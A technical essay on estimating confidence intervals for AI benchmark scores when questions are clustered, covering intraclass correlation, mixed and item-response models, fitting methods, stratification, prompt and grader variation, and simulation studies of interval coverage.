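It is easy to use the wrong ICC, because packages such as Stata report the latent ICC after a logistic mixed model. Martin, Girling and colleagues (2016), in *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials*, warn against putting it directly into the design effect. To get the observed ICC, they fitted an ordinary linear mixed model to the 0/1 outcomes, which is often simpler than converting the latent one. The latent ICC can also be hard to interpret. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion for sample size calculations* cites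 advice to use it only if a continuous quantity could plausibly lie behind the yes/no outcome. That assumption seems reasonable for a long programming task, where an attempt can come close to passing, but less so for recalling a date.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) estimated σ from real data in *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy*. They generated questions from lists of recommended practices in teaching, diet and caregiving, such as limiting alcohol, and tested eight language models on 2,400 questions per field. A mixed model with a random intercept for each practice gave values of σ from about 0.78 to 1.58. These correspond to latent ICCs of 0.16 to 0.43, or observed ICCs of about 0.12 to 0.31 at 50% accuracy. Each practice had at least 44 questions on average, so even the lowest observed ICC implies a design effect of about 6 if the practices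 are treated as a sample from a wider set.

The true correlations may be more complicated, because Chen and colleagues wrote four versions of a question about each scenario. Their equation has no term for the scenario, so it treats these four versions as no more correlated with each other than with other questions about the same practice.

### The random-intercept probit is a multivariate probit

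In a probit with a random intercept, the latent variable of each item is z = μ + u_c + e, where u_c is normal with variance σ² and shared by all items in cluster c, and e is standard normal and independent for each item. The latent variables are therefore jointly normal, each with variance σ² + 1. Two items in the same cluster have covariance σ² because they share u_c, and items in different clusters have covariance zero.

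Dividing every z by √(σ² + 1) sets every variance to 1 without changing the scores. The result is a multivariate probit with mean μ/√(σ² + 1) and with

r = σ²/(σ² + 1) inside clusters, and r = 0 between them

Conversely, any common correlation r with 0 ≤ r < 1 corresponds to σ² = r/(1 − r), so a latent correlation of 0.5 gives σ = 1. The log-odds version behaves much like a multivariate probit, but is not exactly one because its errors are logistic.

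A random intercept cannot produce a negative correlation, because its variance cannot be negative. Negative correlations can occur, for example, when a benchmark includes each question in two forms, one with the correct answer "yes" and one with "no". An AI model that leans towards "yes" will tend to get one form right and the other wrong. Its errors partly cancel, so the score is more certain than the naive standard error implies. The clustered standard error reflects this, but a random-intercept model can at best estimate σ as zero.

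Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke (2021), in *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*, avoid this limit by modelling the covariance between items directly. In their simulations, their model was also more accurate than one with random effects when clusters had few items, there were few test takers or the correlation was weak.

A single random intercept also makes all pairs in a cluster equally correlated. If the cluster is a long passage, the analyst can relax this by adding a random effect for each paragraph. Two questions on the same paragraph then share both effects, while two questions on different paragraphs share only the passage effect.

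### The typical cluster and the average

With β = 2.20, an AI model has a 90% success rate on a typical cluster (u_c = 0). Its average over all clusters is lower because harder clusters reduce the success rate more than easier ones raise it. If σ = 2, the success rate rises 8.5 points to 98.5% on a cluster one standard deviation easier than the typical one, but falls 35 points to 55% on a cluster one standard deviation harder. The average over all clusters is 79.7% for σ = 2 and 86.6% for σ = 1.

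A benchmark reports the average, so converting β alone into a percentage gives the wrong figure. It overstates accuracy above 50% and understates it below. The correct calculation averages the success rate over the distribution of the random effect:

average accuracy = ∫ [1/(1 + e^−(β + u))] φ(u) du

where φ is here the normal density with mean 0 and variance σ². Instead of computing the integral, one can also draw many values of u, convert each β + u into a success rate and take the mean. For a probit, the answer is exactly Φ(μ/√(σ² + 1)). A similar shortcut for the log-odds model, by Zeger and colleagues, is to divide β by √(1 + 0.346σ²) and then convert it to a percentage. In the example with σ = 2 this gives 80.6%, about a point too high.

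Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, tested the effect of this mistake on simulated patients in medical centres. They fitted a mixed model to 1,000 patients from 20 centres and predicted outcomes in other centres. With a latent ICC of 0.3, setting the random effect to zero made the predictions too extreme; the calibration slope was 0.79, where 1 is ideal. Averaging over the random effect gave a slope of 0.98.

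With several random effects, the average should cover every effect that could change in a new sample of questions. One AI model's generalised accuracy therefore averages over the item and cluster effects, including w_jc, but holds the AI model's ability θ_j fixed.

### Item response theory

Educational testers have long used closely related models under the name of item response theory. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has one ability for each test taker and one difficulty d for each item:

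log-odds of a correct answer = θ_j − d_i

When item response models are applied to benchmarks, the test takers are AI models. The basic item response model is the crossed model without cluster effects, and *The Estimation of Item Response Models with the lmer Function* describes how to fit item response models with general mixed-model software. A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each item its own multiplier for ability, because some items separate strong and weak test takers better than others. The equation then contains a product of two unknowns, the multiplier and the ability, so it is no longer linear and the model falls outside the ordinary GLMM.

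*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that both versions rank AI models in the same order on every item. Both also assume local independence, meaning that once ability and difficulty are known, a right answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Questions on a shared passage can violate this assumption.

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added a random effect to deal with this. A testlet is a set of items about the same material, such as a reading passage. In the Rasch version, the equation becomes

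log-odds of a correct answer = θ_j − d_i + w_jc

where w_jc is test taker j's particular advantage or disadvantage on testlet c. Bradlow and colleagues fitted both the standard and the extended model to data from the SAT, the American university admissions test. They warned that the standard model overstates how precisely a test measures ability, which could make an adaptive test stop too early. In their simulations, the size of the error depended on how much the testlet effects varied and on how the test was divided into testlets.

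The warning also applies to AI evaluations such as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which fits the two-parameter model to language models and assumes local independence. Where its benchmarks contain related questions, its ability estimates are probably less certain than the fitted model implies.

The item difficulties d_i absorb the passage's overall difficulty, so it doesn't need a separate term here. This works for comparing test takers on the same exam. But a new set of passages could be easier or harder for everyone, so estimates of generalised accuracy must also account for u_c.

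### Which variances the data can reveal

A single run of one AI model gives one answer per item. If each cluster contains at least two items, these answers are enough to estimate how much the AI model's success rate varies between clusters. But they cannot show whether a passage is hard for every AI model or only for this one, because the shared cluster effect u_c and the model-specific effect w_jc always appear as a sum.

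One answer per item is also not enough to separate differences between items from randomness in the answers. Suppose one probit model has cluster variance 1 and no item effects, while another has cluster variance 2, item variance 1 and a mean √2 times as large. Clusters account for 1/(1 + 1) of the latent variance in the first model and 2/(2 + 1 + 1) in the second, so both have a latent correlation of 0.5. They also have the same average accuracy and give every pattern of answers the same probability. In the log-odds version, the two models would differ, but too little to detect in real data.

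| Data | What the analyst can estimate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| One AI model, one answer per item | Total variation between clusters | Item differences and randomness in answers; shared and model-specific difficulty |
| One AI model, repeated answers | Also variation between items | Shared and model-specific difficulty |
| Several AI models, one answer each | Ability, shared difficulty of items and clusters, model-specific cluster effects | An AI model's particular trouble with an item, and randomness in its answers |
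| Several AI models, repeated answers | All of these separately | – |

The third row describes most leaderboards. Hardy and colleagues rarely had more than one attempt by the same AI model and scaffold at the same task, so they combined the interaction of all three with the random variation in single answers.

The first row is enough for an error bar on one AI model's generalised accuracy, because only the total variation between clusters matters. An analyst who takes σ from a fit to several AI models has to add the variances of u_c and w_jc. Using only the variance of the shared term u_c would make the error bar too narrow.

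Estimating each of these variances also requires enough groups. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 30 practices per field and at least six AI models. They judged a full item response model infeasible because it typically requires 300 or more test takers with independent answers.

### Fitting the model

To fit the model by maximum likelihood, the computer has to average over u_c, which it does not know. For each cluster,

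probability of the answers = ∫ [product of the probabilities of each answer, given u] φ(u) du

For a passage with ten questions, this integral is one-dimensional, whereas the general multivariate probit requires a ten-dimensional one. The likelihood of the whole benchmark is the product of the integrals for each cluster.

Quadrature replaces each integral with a weighted sum over a few chosen values of u. Adaptive quadrature chooses these values separately for each cluster, placing them where the integrand is largest, for example at high values of u for a passage with only right answers. The Laplace approximation uses a single point, the most likely u for the cluster, and replaces the integrand with a normal curve that has the same height and curvature at that point.

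With few yes/no answers per cluster, that curve can fit poorly. For example, in clusters of two items with β = 0 and σ = 2, the exact probability that both answers are correct is 0.349, but the Laplace approximation gives 0.340. The exact probability that the first is correct and the second wrong is 0.151, but the approximation gives 0.144. These errors shrink as σ gets smaller, so the approximation understates the likelihood of large values of σ, and the estimate of σ comes out too low.

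Adding clusters does not help, because every cluster contributes its own error to the product. In *Exact Gradient Evaluation for Adaptive Quadrature Approximate Marginal Likelihood in Mixed Models* (2023), Stringer simulated many small groups of binary data and found that intervals from the Laplace approximation performed badly, while adaptive quadrature reached the intended coverage when it used enough points. This qualifies a 1995 comparison of five methods by Pinheiro and Bates, which, according to *MM Algorithms for Variance Component Estimation and Selection* (2017), found that the Laplace approximation and adaptive quadrature offered the best mix of efficiency and accuracy.

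Penalised quasi-likelihood is faster still. It repeatedly approximates the yes/no model with a linear one and fits that. Breslow and Clayton, who developed it for mixed models in 1993, found that it underestimates the variances for clustered binary data. *Aspects of likelihood inference* (2013) describes later simulations in which it had larger bias and variance than a method that fits the outcomes in pairs. Underestimating σ makes a benchmark's error bars too narrow, which is the problem the mixed model is supposed to fix.

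With crossed effects, the likelihood no longer splits into small integrals, because each item's effect influences every AI model's answers and each AI model's ability influences its answers to every item. This makes quadrature impractical. The Laplace approximation still works, and its error is less of a concern when each group has hundreds of answers, as each template does in the multilingual data of Enevoldsen and colleagues.

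Markov chain Monte Carlo is the main alternative. Like the data augmentation used for the multivariate probit, it draws plausible values of all the unknowns in turn. Bradlow and colleagues fitted their testlet model this way, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software uses the method for AI evaluations. The method requires prior distributions for the variances. These priors hardly matter with hundreds of passages, but with ten templates the prior for σ can noticeably change the width of the error bar.

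### Modelling the average directly

Liang and Zeger's method, known as generalised estimating equations (GEE), has no random effects. It models the average success rate itself:

log-odds of the average success rate = β + β₁x

The analyst gives GEE a working guess at the correlation within clusters, and the standard errors are valid in large samples even if that guess is wrong. No integration is needed because β describes the average. With no features and a working guess of zero correlation, GEE gives exactly the benchmark score and, after conversion from log-odds to percentage points, its clustered standard error.

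A different working guess can change the score itself. If the analyst assumes a common correlation ρ, a cluster of m items gets a weight of m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] instead of m. With ρ = 0.2, a passage with 50 questions counts only 1.7 times as much as a passage with five. This weighting is more efficient if accuracy is unrelated to the number of questions. But if long passages have more questions and are also harder, the estimate will be higher than the benchmark score. Roberts and colleagues note that mixed models also weight clusters this way.

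GEE cannot separate the effects of items, clusters and AI models, so it does not replace the mixed model for finding where the variation comes from. But it needs fewer assumptions to estimate a single score with an error bar.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model keeps the idea that each cluster has its own success rate, but draws the rate directly from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, a and b, determine its shape. The average success rate is p = a/(a + b), and the variance of the rates across clusters is p(1 − p)/(a + b + 1). Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives the ICC:

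ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

This is the observed ICC, so it can go directly into the design effect. For an average of 70% and ρ = 0.2, a + b must be 4, so a = 2.8 and b = 1.2. After one correct answer, the chance of a second is (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) = 3.8/5, or 76%, as in any model with this average and ρ. After two correct answers, the chance of a third is 4.8/6, or 80%, and so on. Multiplying these chances gives a 17% probability that the AI model gets all ten questions on a passage right, compared with 3% if the questions were independent.

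The beta-binomial model gives all items in a cluster the same success rate, so it cannot include crossed effects or a feature that differs between those items, such as question length. Roberts and colleagues preferred normal random effects for their simulations, partly because these allow for such features. If a beta-binomial and a mixed model have the same p and ρ, they imply the same standard error for the score, since the design effect depends on nothing else. They can still give different predictions of how many passages an AI model will fail completely.

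## Which kinds of sharing make a score less certain

Statisticians developed clustered standard errors and mixed models for data such as patients in clinics and pupils in schools. The same arithmetic works for any grouped yes/no outcomes, including benchmark answers. But benchmark answers can share much more than a reading passage. They all come from one AI model, usually follow the same instructions and often go to the same grader. If everything they shared widened the error bar, we could learn very little from a benchmark score.

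Something that answers share widens the error bar only if it would change when the study was repeated with the same aim. Repeats of a study of schools in general would sample different schools, so the random choice of schools affects all the pupils in a school together. Repeats of a reading benchmark would use new passages if the aim is to measure generalised accuracy, and the same passages if the aim is to measure benchmark accuracy.

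### Clusters drawn from a wider set

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) ask why economists adjust for some groups, such as states, but not for others, such as genders. They answer that the choice depends on how researchers collected the data, not on whether outcomes within a group are correlated. For a simple average, researchers need to cluster if they first drew some groups from a larger set and then drew people from those groups. If they drew people directly from the whole population, the naive standard error is correct, no matter how similar people in the same state are.

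The earlier example had 1,000 items in 100 clusters of ten, with 70% correct and ρ = 0.2. If the benchmark's builders drew 100 passages from a large archive and wrote ten questions on each, the 95% interval is ±4.8 points. If they instead drew 1,000 questions at random from a huge question bank on 100 topics, and got about ten per topic, the interval is only ±2.8 points. It is narrower because each question was drawn separately, even though the answers are just as correlated.

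The scores look the same in both cases, so you can't tell from them which interval is right. Abadie and colleagues say that information has to come from outside the sample. Calculating both standard errors and reporting the larger one to be safe is a mistake, because the larger one can be far too large. In a 2017 draft of their paper, Abadie and colleagues simulated a population of 10 million people in 100 clusters and drew about 100,000 at random. The clustered standard error for a treatment's effect was 0.100, while the correct one was 0.004.

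The larger set is sometimes not much larger than the sample. Let q be the share of all existing clusters that the benchmark includes. Abadie and colleagues show that the correct variance of an estimated treatment effect is then a weighted average, and the same holds for a benchmark score:

variance of the score = q × (variance if the benchmark included every cluster) + (1 − q) × (clustered variance)

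Suppose the 100 clusters are manuals from a company that has 200, and the ten questions on each are a small sample of the possible ones. Then q is 1/2 and the interval is ±3.8 points. It would be ±4.8 if the company had thousands of manuals, and ±2.5 if the benchmark covered all the company's manuals.

Miller assumes that benchmark questions come from a hypothetical, infinite population, which sets q to zero. Abadie and colleagues object to this assumption in economics, where researchers often have data on every cluster they care about, such as all the US states. Miller's assumption seems reasonable for DROP, since far more suitable passages exist than the 588 in the benchmark, but it would be wrong for the company with 200 manuals.

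### Fixed items in separate sessions

If an AI model answers each item in a separate session, one answer cannot affect another, whereas patients in a clinic can infect one another and pupils in a school learn from their classmates. With fixed items, the only remaining uncertainty is therefore the randomness in each answer, and clustering by passage would make the error bar on benchmark accuracy too wide.

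Repeated runs measure this remaining uncertainty directly, and it can be large on small benchmarks. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds on three sets of mathematics problems, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between seeds. The highest figures are for the two smallest sets, one of which has 30 problems. If the answers to 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of the score cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The highest figures may therefore be full ranges of scores rather than standard deviations, or something may have affected many answers in the same run.

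As Wang points out, repeated runs can neither measure nor reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items.

### Fixed subjects

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has questions on 57 subjects. An AI model may do much better in some subjects than in others, which makes its scores within a subject correlated. But a new version of MMLU would have new questions on the same 57 subjects. Survey statisticians call such fixed groups strata. Chance does not determine which strata a sample contains, so differences between them should not widen the error bar.

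Suppose a benchmark has 500 history questions and 500 physics questions, and a model gets 90% of the first and 50% of the second. The overall score is 70% and the naive interval is ±2.8 points. Clustering by subject gives ±28 points, as if the next version might replace history and physics with two other subjects. The correct formula for fixed subjects adds up the uncertainty within each one:

stratified standard error = √(sum over subjects of w² × p(1 − p)/n)

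where w is the subject's share of the total score, p is the model's accuracy in that subject and n is the number of questions on it. The interval is ±2.6 points, slightly narrower than the naive one, because each repeat contains exactly 500 questions on the easier subject.

A benchmark can contain both clusters and strata. MGSM's mathematics problems are a sample from a wider set, so an estimate of generalised accuracy should cluster by problem. How to treat its ten languages depends on the claim. They are strata if the claim is about those languages only. If someone uses MGSM to estimate accuracy across the world's languages, they are clusters too, and ten is a small sample.

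### One AI model

All the answers behind a benchmark score come from the same AI model, but this doesn't make the score less certain, because the score describes that model and a repeat would test the same model again. A medical study, by contrast, usually estimates an average over patients, so a thousand measurements of one patient are of little use.

Suppose all AI models average 70% accuracy on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points across models. Answers from the same model then have an ICC of 0.01/0.21, or 0.048, and the design effect for 1,000 of them is about 49. This raises the standard error from 1.45 to 10.1 points. The larger standard error is correct if someone uses one randomly chosen model's score to estimate the average for all AI models. If the items are unrelated, the standard error for that model's own accuracy is still 1.45 points.

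Educational testers make the same distinction in generalisability theory, a method for separating the sources of error in test scores. They first choose an object of measurement, which is whatever the test is supposed to tell apart. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to AI benchmarks with the AI system as the object. It defines reliability as

reliability = variance between systems / (variance between systems + error variance)

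Differences in overall ability appear in the numerator because they are what the benchmark is meant to detect. The error variance includes effects such as a system's particular trouble with some items, and these effects average out as the number of items grows.

Sharing one model does matter for claims about how developers trained it, such as the claim that a training method improves reasoning. Repeating that experiment would mean training a new model, so each training run is a cluster. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same training recipe with different random seeds, which changed some of the initial weights and the order of the data. The questions were fixed and the models answered without randomness, so any difference in scores came from training. The benchmark had 1,000 items and a sampling error of ±3.4 points, but the variation between training runs was about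 twice as large.

Other kinds of training vary less. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes and found the results largely stable, with some exceptions. The amount of variation also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds, and accuracy on one language task had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.2).

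Two or three runs are usually too few to compare training methods. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two methods with three runs each, and every run of one method beat every run of the other. An exact rank test still gave a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs each. Six results can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of these every result in one group beats every result in the other, which makes the minimum 2/20. With four runs each, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

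For the same reason, a claim about a family of models requires testing several members of the family. Adding questions makes the estimate for each member more precise but does not show how much the members differ.

### One prompt wording

Most benchmarks give every item the same instructions, such as a request to reply with a single letter. If these instructions lower a model's overall score by two points, the analyst can't detect this from the data. All the items form one cluster, and the clustered standard error for a single cluster is always zero. No other adjustment within the data can help, because the data include no results under different instructions.

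This adds no uncertainty if the target is accuracy under exactly those instructions. It does if the reader wants to know how the model performs under any reasonable wording. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats wordings as random effects. In a simplified version of the model, with N unrelated items that each appear in V wordings,

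variance of the score = A/N + B/V + C/(N × V)

A is the variance between items, and B is the variance in average accuracy between wordings. C covers how a wording affects individual items differently, plus the randomness in answers. With one wording, V is 1 and adding items does not reduce B.

Suppose average accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across wordings. With 1,000 items and a score of 70%, the naive 95% interval covers the accuracy averaged over wordings about 75% of the time. With 10,000 items, coverage falls to 34%, because the interval is narrower but still centered on the result for one wording. Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two AI models. With one AI judge and one judging prompt, coverage was reasonable for 100 comparisons but fell to 78% for 2,000.

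Many studies of prompt sensitivity measure C rather than B. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models gave different answers to 15–30% of questions when the wording changed. If the gains and losses cancel out, the average score stays the same.

In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models about 20 rewordings of each problem from three benchmarks. The share of problems that a model solved in at least one version was on average 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it solved in every version. But this gap would be large even if no wording were better than another. If each of 21 versions independently had a 90% chance of a correct answer, a model would solve every version of only 11% of problems and at least one version of nearly every problem. Its average accuracy on every wording would still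 be 90%.

Three recent studies measured changes in the average itself. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (*Brittlebench*, 2026) paraphrased the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, 2025) tested questions about images in 48 formats that differed only in how they labelled and separated the answer options. Messing tried four prompts on MMLU.

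| Study | AI model | What changed | Best minus worst average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Three kinds of paraphrase | 0.4 points |
| Romanou and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Three kinds of paraphrase | 5.7 points |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | GPT-5.2-mini | 48 option formats | 4.2 points |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48 option formats | 9.1 points |
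| Messing | Three models together | Four prompts | 1.4 points |

The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of wordings tested, so it overstates the typical effect of wording. If the results were normally distributed, a gap of 4.2 points across 48 formats would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and 1.4 points across four prompts to about 0.7. Some of this variation is chance variation on individual items. These standard deviations are smaller than the naive standard error for 1,000 items, but they would be larger than the one for 10,000.

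For some models and tasks, changing the prompt has no measurable effect. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test under three prompt conditions, and found no significant differences between the conditions. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, it could rule out differences of more than two points. However, the leading models scored 97–99%, which left little room for a better prompt to help.

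Occasionally a prompt fails completely. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 98.7% of the questions in a legal task when the prompt included worked examples, although only about half the correct answers were "yes". With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" to 45.5%. Messing had to exclude a fifth MMLU prompt that did not ask for a letter, because many of the replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. It seems better to find and fix such failures than to include them in a general estimate of B.

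For AI agents, the scaffold plays a similar role to the prompt. Messing reanalysed results from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, for 17 models and six scaffolds. Scores varied with how well the model suited the scaffold, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals leave out this variation because they reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks.

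To estimate B, an evaluator has to try several wordings, preferably on the same items. The evaluator can reduce its effect without extra runs by spreading the items across wordings. If ten wordings are randomly assigned to 100 items each, a standard deviation of 2 points between wordings contributes only 2/√10, or about 0.6 points, to the uncertainty. The evaluator still has to judge which wordings are reasonable. Messing requires all versions to keep the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning, but no complete list of such prompts exists to sample from.

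### Dependence created by the test procedure

Separate sessions keep one answer from influencing another. If an AI model answers ten questions about a passage in a single conversation, it can see its earlier answers, and an early mistake may lead to others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 such conversations, and in each one the model has a 20% chance of misreading the passage and getting all ten questions wrong. Otherwise it gets them all right. Its expected accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of 4.0 points. If it answered each question in a separate session, with the same 80% chance of getting each one right, the standard error would be 1.3 points.

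When questions share a conversation, clustering affects benchmark accuracy as well as generalised accuracy, because rerunning the benchmark with the same passages would produce new misreadings. To measure the effect, the evaluator has to rerun whole conversations, because rerunning one question with the earlier answers held fixed would miss it.

When earlier answers affect later ones, predicting the score in separate sessions requires a recursive model, such as the recursive probit, rather than a random effect for each conversation. Clustering by conversation is enough for an error bar on generalised accuracy, as long as no passage appears in more than one conversation.

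Agent memory is harder to deal with. An agent that saves notes after each task can carry a bad idea through the rest of the benchmark, so the entire run may be one cluster. The evaluator then needs several complete runs, each starting with an empty memory. Changing the order of the tasks between runs helps separate the effect of the notes from the difficulty of the tasks. Clearing the memory after every task removes the problem, but if users will let the agent keep its notes, the benchmark then tests a different system from the one they will use.

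A tool outage affects many tasks without any answer influencing another, so it should be modelled as a shared random effect. Suppose one run in five has an outage that makes 5% of the tasks fail. A model with 70% accuracy loses 3.5 points in those runs, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, about as large as the naive standard error for 1,000 items. The affected tasks may come from unrelated passages, so clustering by passage would not capture this correlation. The evaluator needs a log of when and where each task ran. If the log shows an outage unrelated to the AI model, rerunning the affected tasks is simpler than modelling the outage.

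A faulty grader is also a shared cause, but adding a random effect does not always help. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, a fixed scoring rule gave Google's Gemma-2 accuracies from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Most of the apparent sensitivity to prompts came from the scoring rule. A rule that rejects correct answers does so in every repeat, which biases the score in a way that no error bar reflects. The evaluator has to find this bias by checking a sample of the graded answers.

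If the grader is one of several AI models that could reasonably do the job, its strictness can be treated as a random effect. Messing used three AI judges on 141 items from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. With only one judge, Messing could not have detected these differences from the data. Even three judges give only a rough estimate of how much judges differ.

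The table lists the target that each kind of sharing makes less certain, along with a suitable model and the data it needs.

| What the answers share | Target affected | Suitable model | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage or template from a wider set | Generalised accuracy | Clustered standard error or random effect for each cluster | Cluster labels and many clusters |
| Fixed subject | Neither accuracy | Stratified standard error | Subject labels |
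| AI model | Claims about a training method or model family | Random effect for each training run or model | Several training runs or models |
| Prompt wording or scaffold | Accuracy under other wordings or scaffolds | Random effect for each wording or scaffold | Several wordings or scaffolds, preferably on the same items |
| Conversation or agent memory | Both accuracies | Recursive model | Order of the items and complete repeated runs |
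| Tool outage | Both accuracies | Random effect for each affected period or machine | Logs and repeated runs |
| Grader | Accuracy as other graders would judge it | Random effect for each grader | Several graders on the same answers, plus human checks for bias |

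## What simulations show about confidence intervals for grouped questions

Even with the right clusters, a method that allows for shared passages can give intervals that are too narrow, for instance because the benchmark has only ten passages. Measuring coverage would reveal this, but nobody can do that on a real benchmark because it requires knowing the model's true generalised accuracy, which the benchmark is meant to estimate.

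In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true accuracy, generates answers from it, computes an interval and checks whether the interval contains the chosen value. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and estimates coverage as the share of intervals that contain the true accuracy. With 1,000 repetitions, the estimate for a method with true coverage of 95% will usually fall between 93.6% and 96.4%, so a difference of one percentage point could easily be chance.

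*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated benchmarks with 250 clusters in three settings and found that the clustered standard error was on average 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive one. If the naive 95% interval's only fault is that its standard error is too small, we can calculate its coverage from the normal distribution. At a ratio of 1.4, the interval extends 1.96/1.4 = 1.4 correct standard errors to each side, so it covers the true accuracy 84% of the time. At a ratio of 2.1, coverage is 65%.

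Confidence intervals that allowed for clusters had about the intended 95% coverage in two simulations with about 100 or more clusters of equal size. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) simulated 10,000 items in clusters of up to 100. Its clustered intervals reached 95% coverage, while intervals that ignored the clusters fell short. Zhou and colleagues simulated 99 problems with five runs each, and their clustered intervals covered generalised accuracy in 94.9% to 95.6% of datasets.

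### Why few clusters make intervals too narrow

The clustered standard error is calculated from how far each cluster's score lies from the overall observed score, because the true accuracy is unknown. The observed score is the average of these same clusters, so they lie closer to it than to the true accuracy. With k clusters of equal size, the estimated variance averages (k − 1)/k of the correct variance. For ten clusters, it is on average 10% too low, which makes the standard error about 5% too low.

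A larger problem is that the standard error is itself a rough estimate, based on only ten numbers when there are ten passages. If the passages in the sample happen to be similar, the standard error is far too small and the interval often misses the true accuracy. Samples with unusually wide intervals do not make up for these misses. The usual remedy is to replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

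The table shows how large the problem is when clusters are all the same size and their average scores are normally distributed. The last column includes both corrections.

| Clusters | Coverage of score ± 1.96 clustered standard errors | Multiplier from the t distribution | Widening needed for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 | 58% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 22% |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 | 10% |
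| 50 | 94% | 2.01 | 4% |

Confidence intervals can be less reliable than this on real benchmarks. If a model gets nearly every question right on most passages but fails badly on a few, a small sample may contain none of the bad passages. The score is then too high and the standard error is too small.

### Small benchmarks with clustered questions

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks of this kind. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating the average of many independent scores as normally distributed. They generated each clustered dataset as follows:

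1. Draw the model's overall accuracy θ at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Draw a concentration d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.
3. For each cluster, draw a success rate from a beta distribution with a = dθ and b = d(1 − θ), so that the average rate is θ.
4. Mark each answer right or wrong at random, using its cluster's success rate.

Since a + b = d, the beta-binomial formula gives an ICC of 1/(d + 1). The clusters differ greatly when d is small and become more similar as d grows.

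Bowyer and colleagues simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 values of θ and generated 200 datasets from each value. They compared the naive interval, the interval from Miller's clustered standard error, and bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers. They also tested the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, two standard choices for independent yes/no data, and Bayesian intervals with and without clusters.

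The Bayesian method with clusters uses the four steps above as its model. The computer draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the distributions in steps 1 and 2. It then weights each pair by how probable that pair makes the observed number of right answers in every cluster. The interval is the central 95% of the weighted values of θ.

Only this method had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage on small datasets. Bowyer and colleagues show the clustered results as graphs and give only one coverage figure as a number. With 100 independent questions, the naive 95% interval covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

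The clustered standard error can fail badly when there are few questions. Suppose an AI has 90% accuracy and answers ten questions in five pairs, with an ICC of 0.5. Under the beta-binomial model, the AI gets both questions in a pair right 85.5% of the time, and all ten right 0.855⁵ = 46% of the time. When all ten are right, the clustered standard error is zero and the interval contains only 100%, so it misses the true accuracy of 90%. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 54%.

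One objection is that the winning method had an unfair advantage, because its own model and prior distributions generated the data. Under those conditions, a correctly computed 95% Bayesian interval is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of datasets on average, whatever their size. The main result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on real data.

Bowyer and colleagues addressed part of this objection. They generated accuracies from three other distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%, but still fitted the model with a uniform prior. They also fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95% and simulated 3,000 datasets for each value. The clustered Bayesian intervals stayed close to the right coverage, while the other methods still had poor coverage on small datasets.

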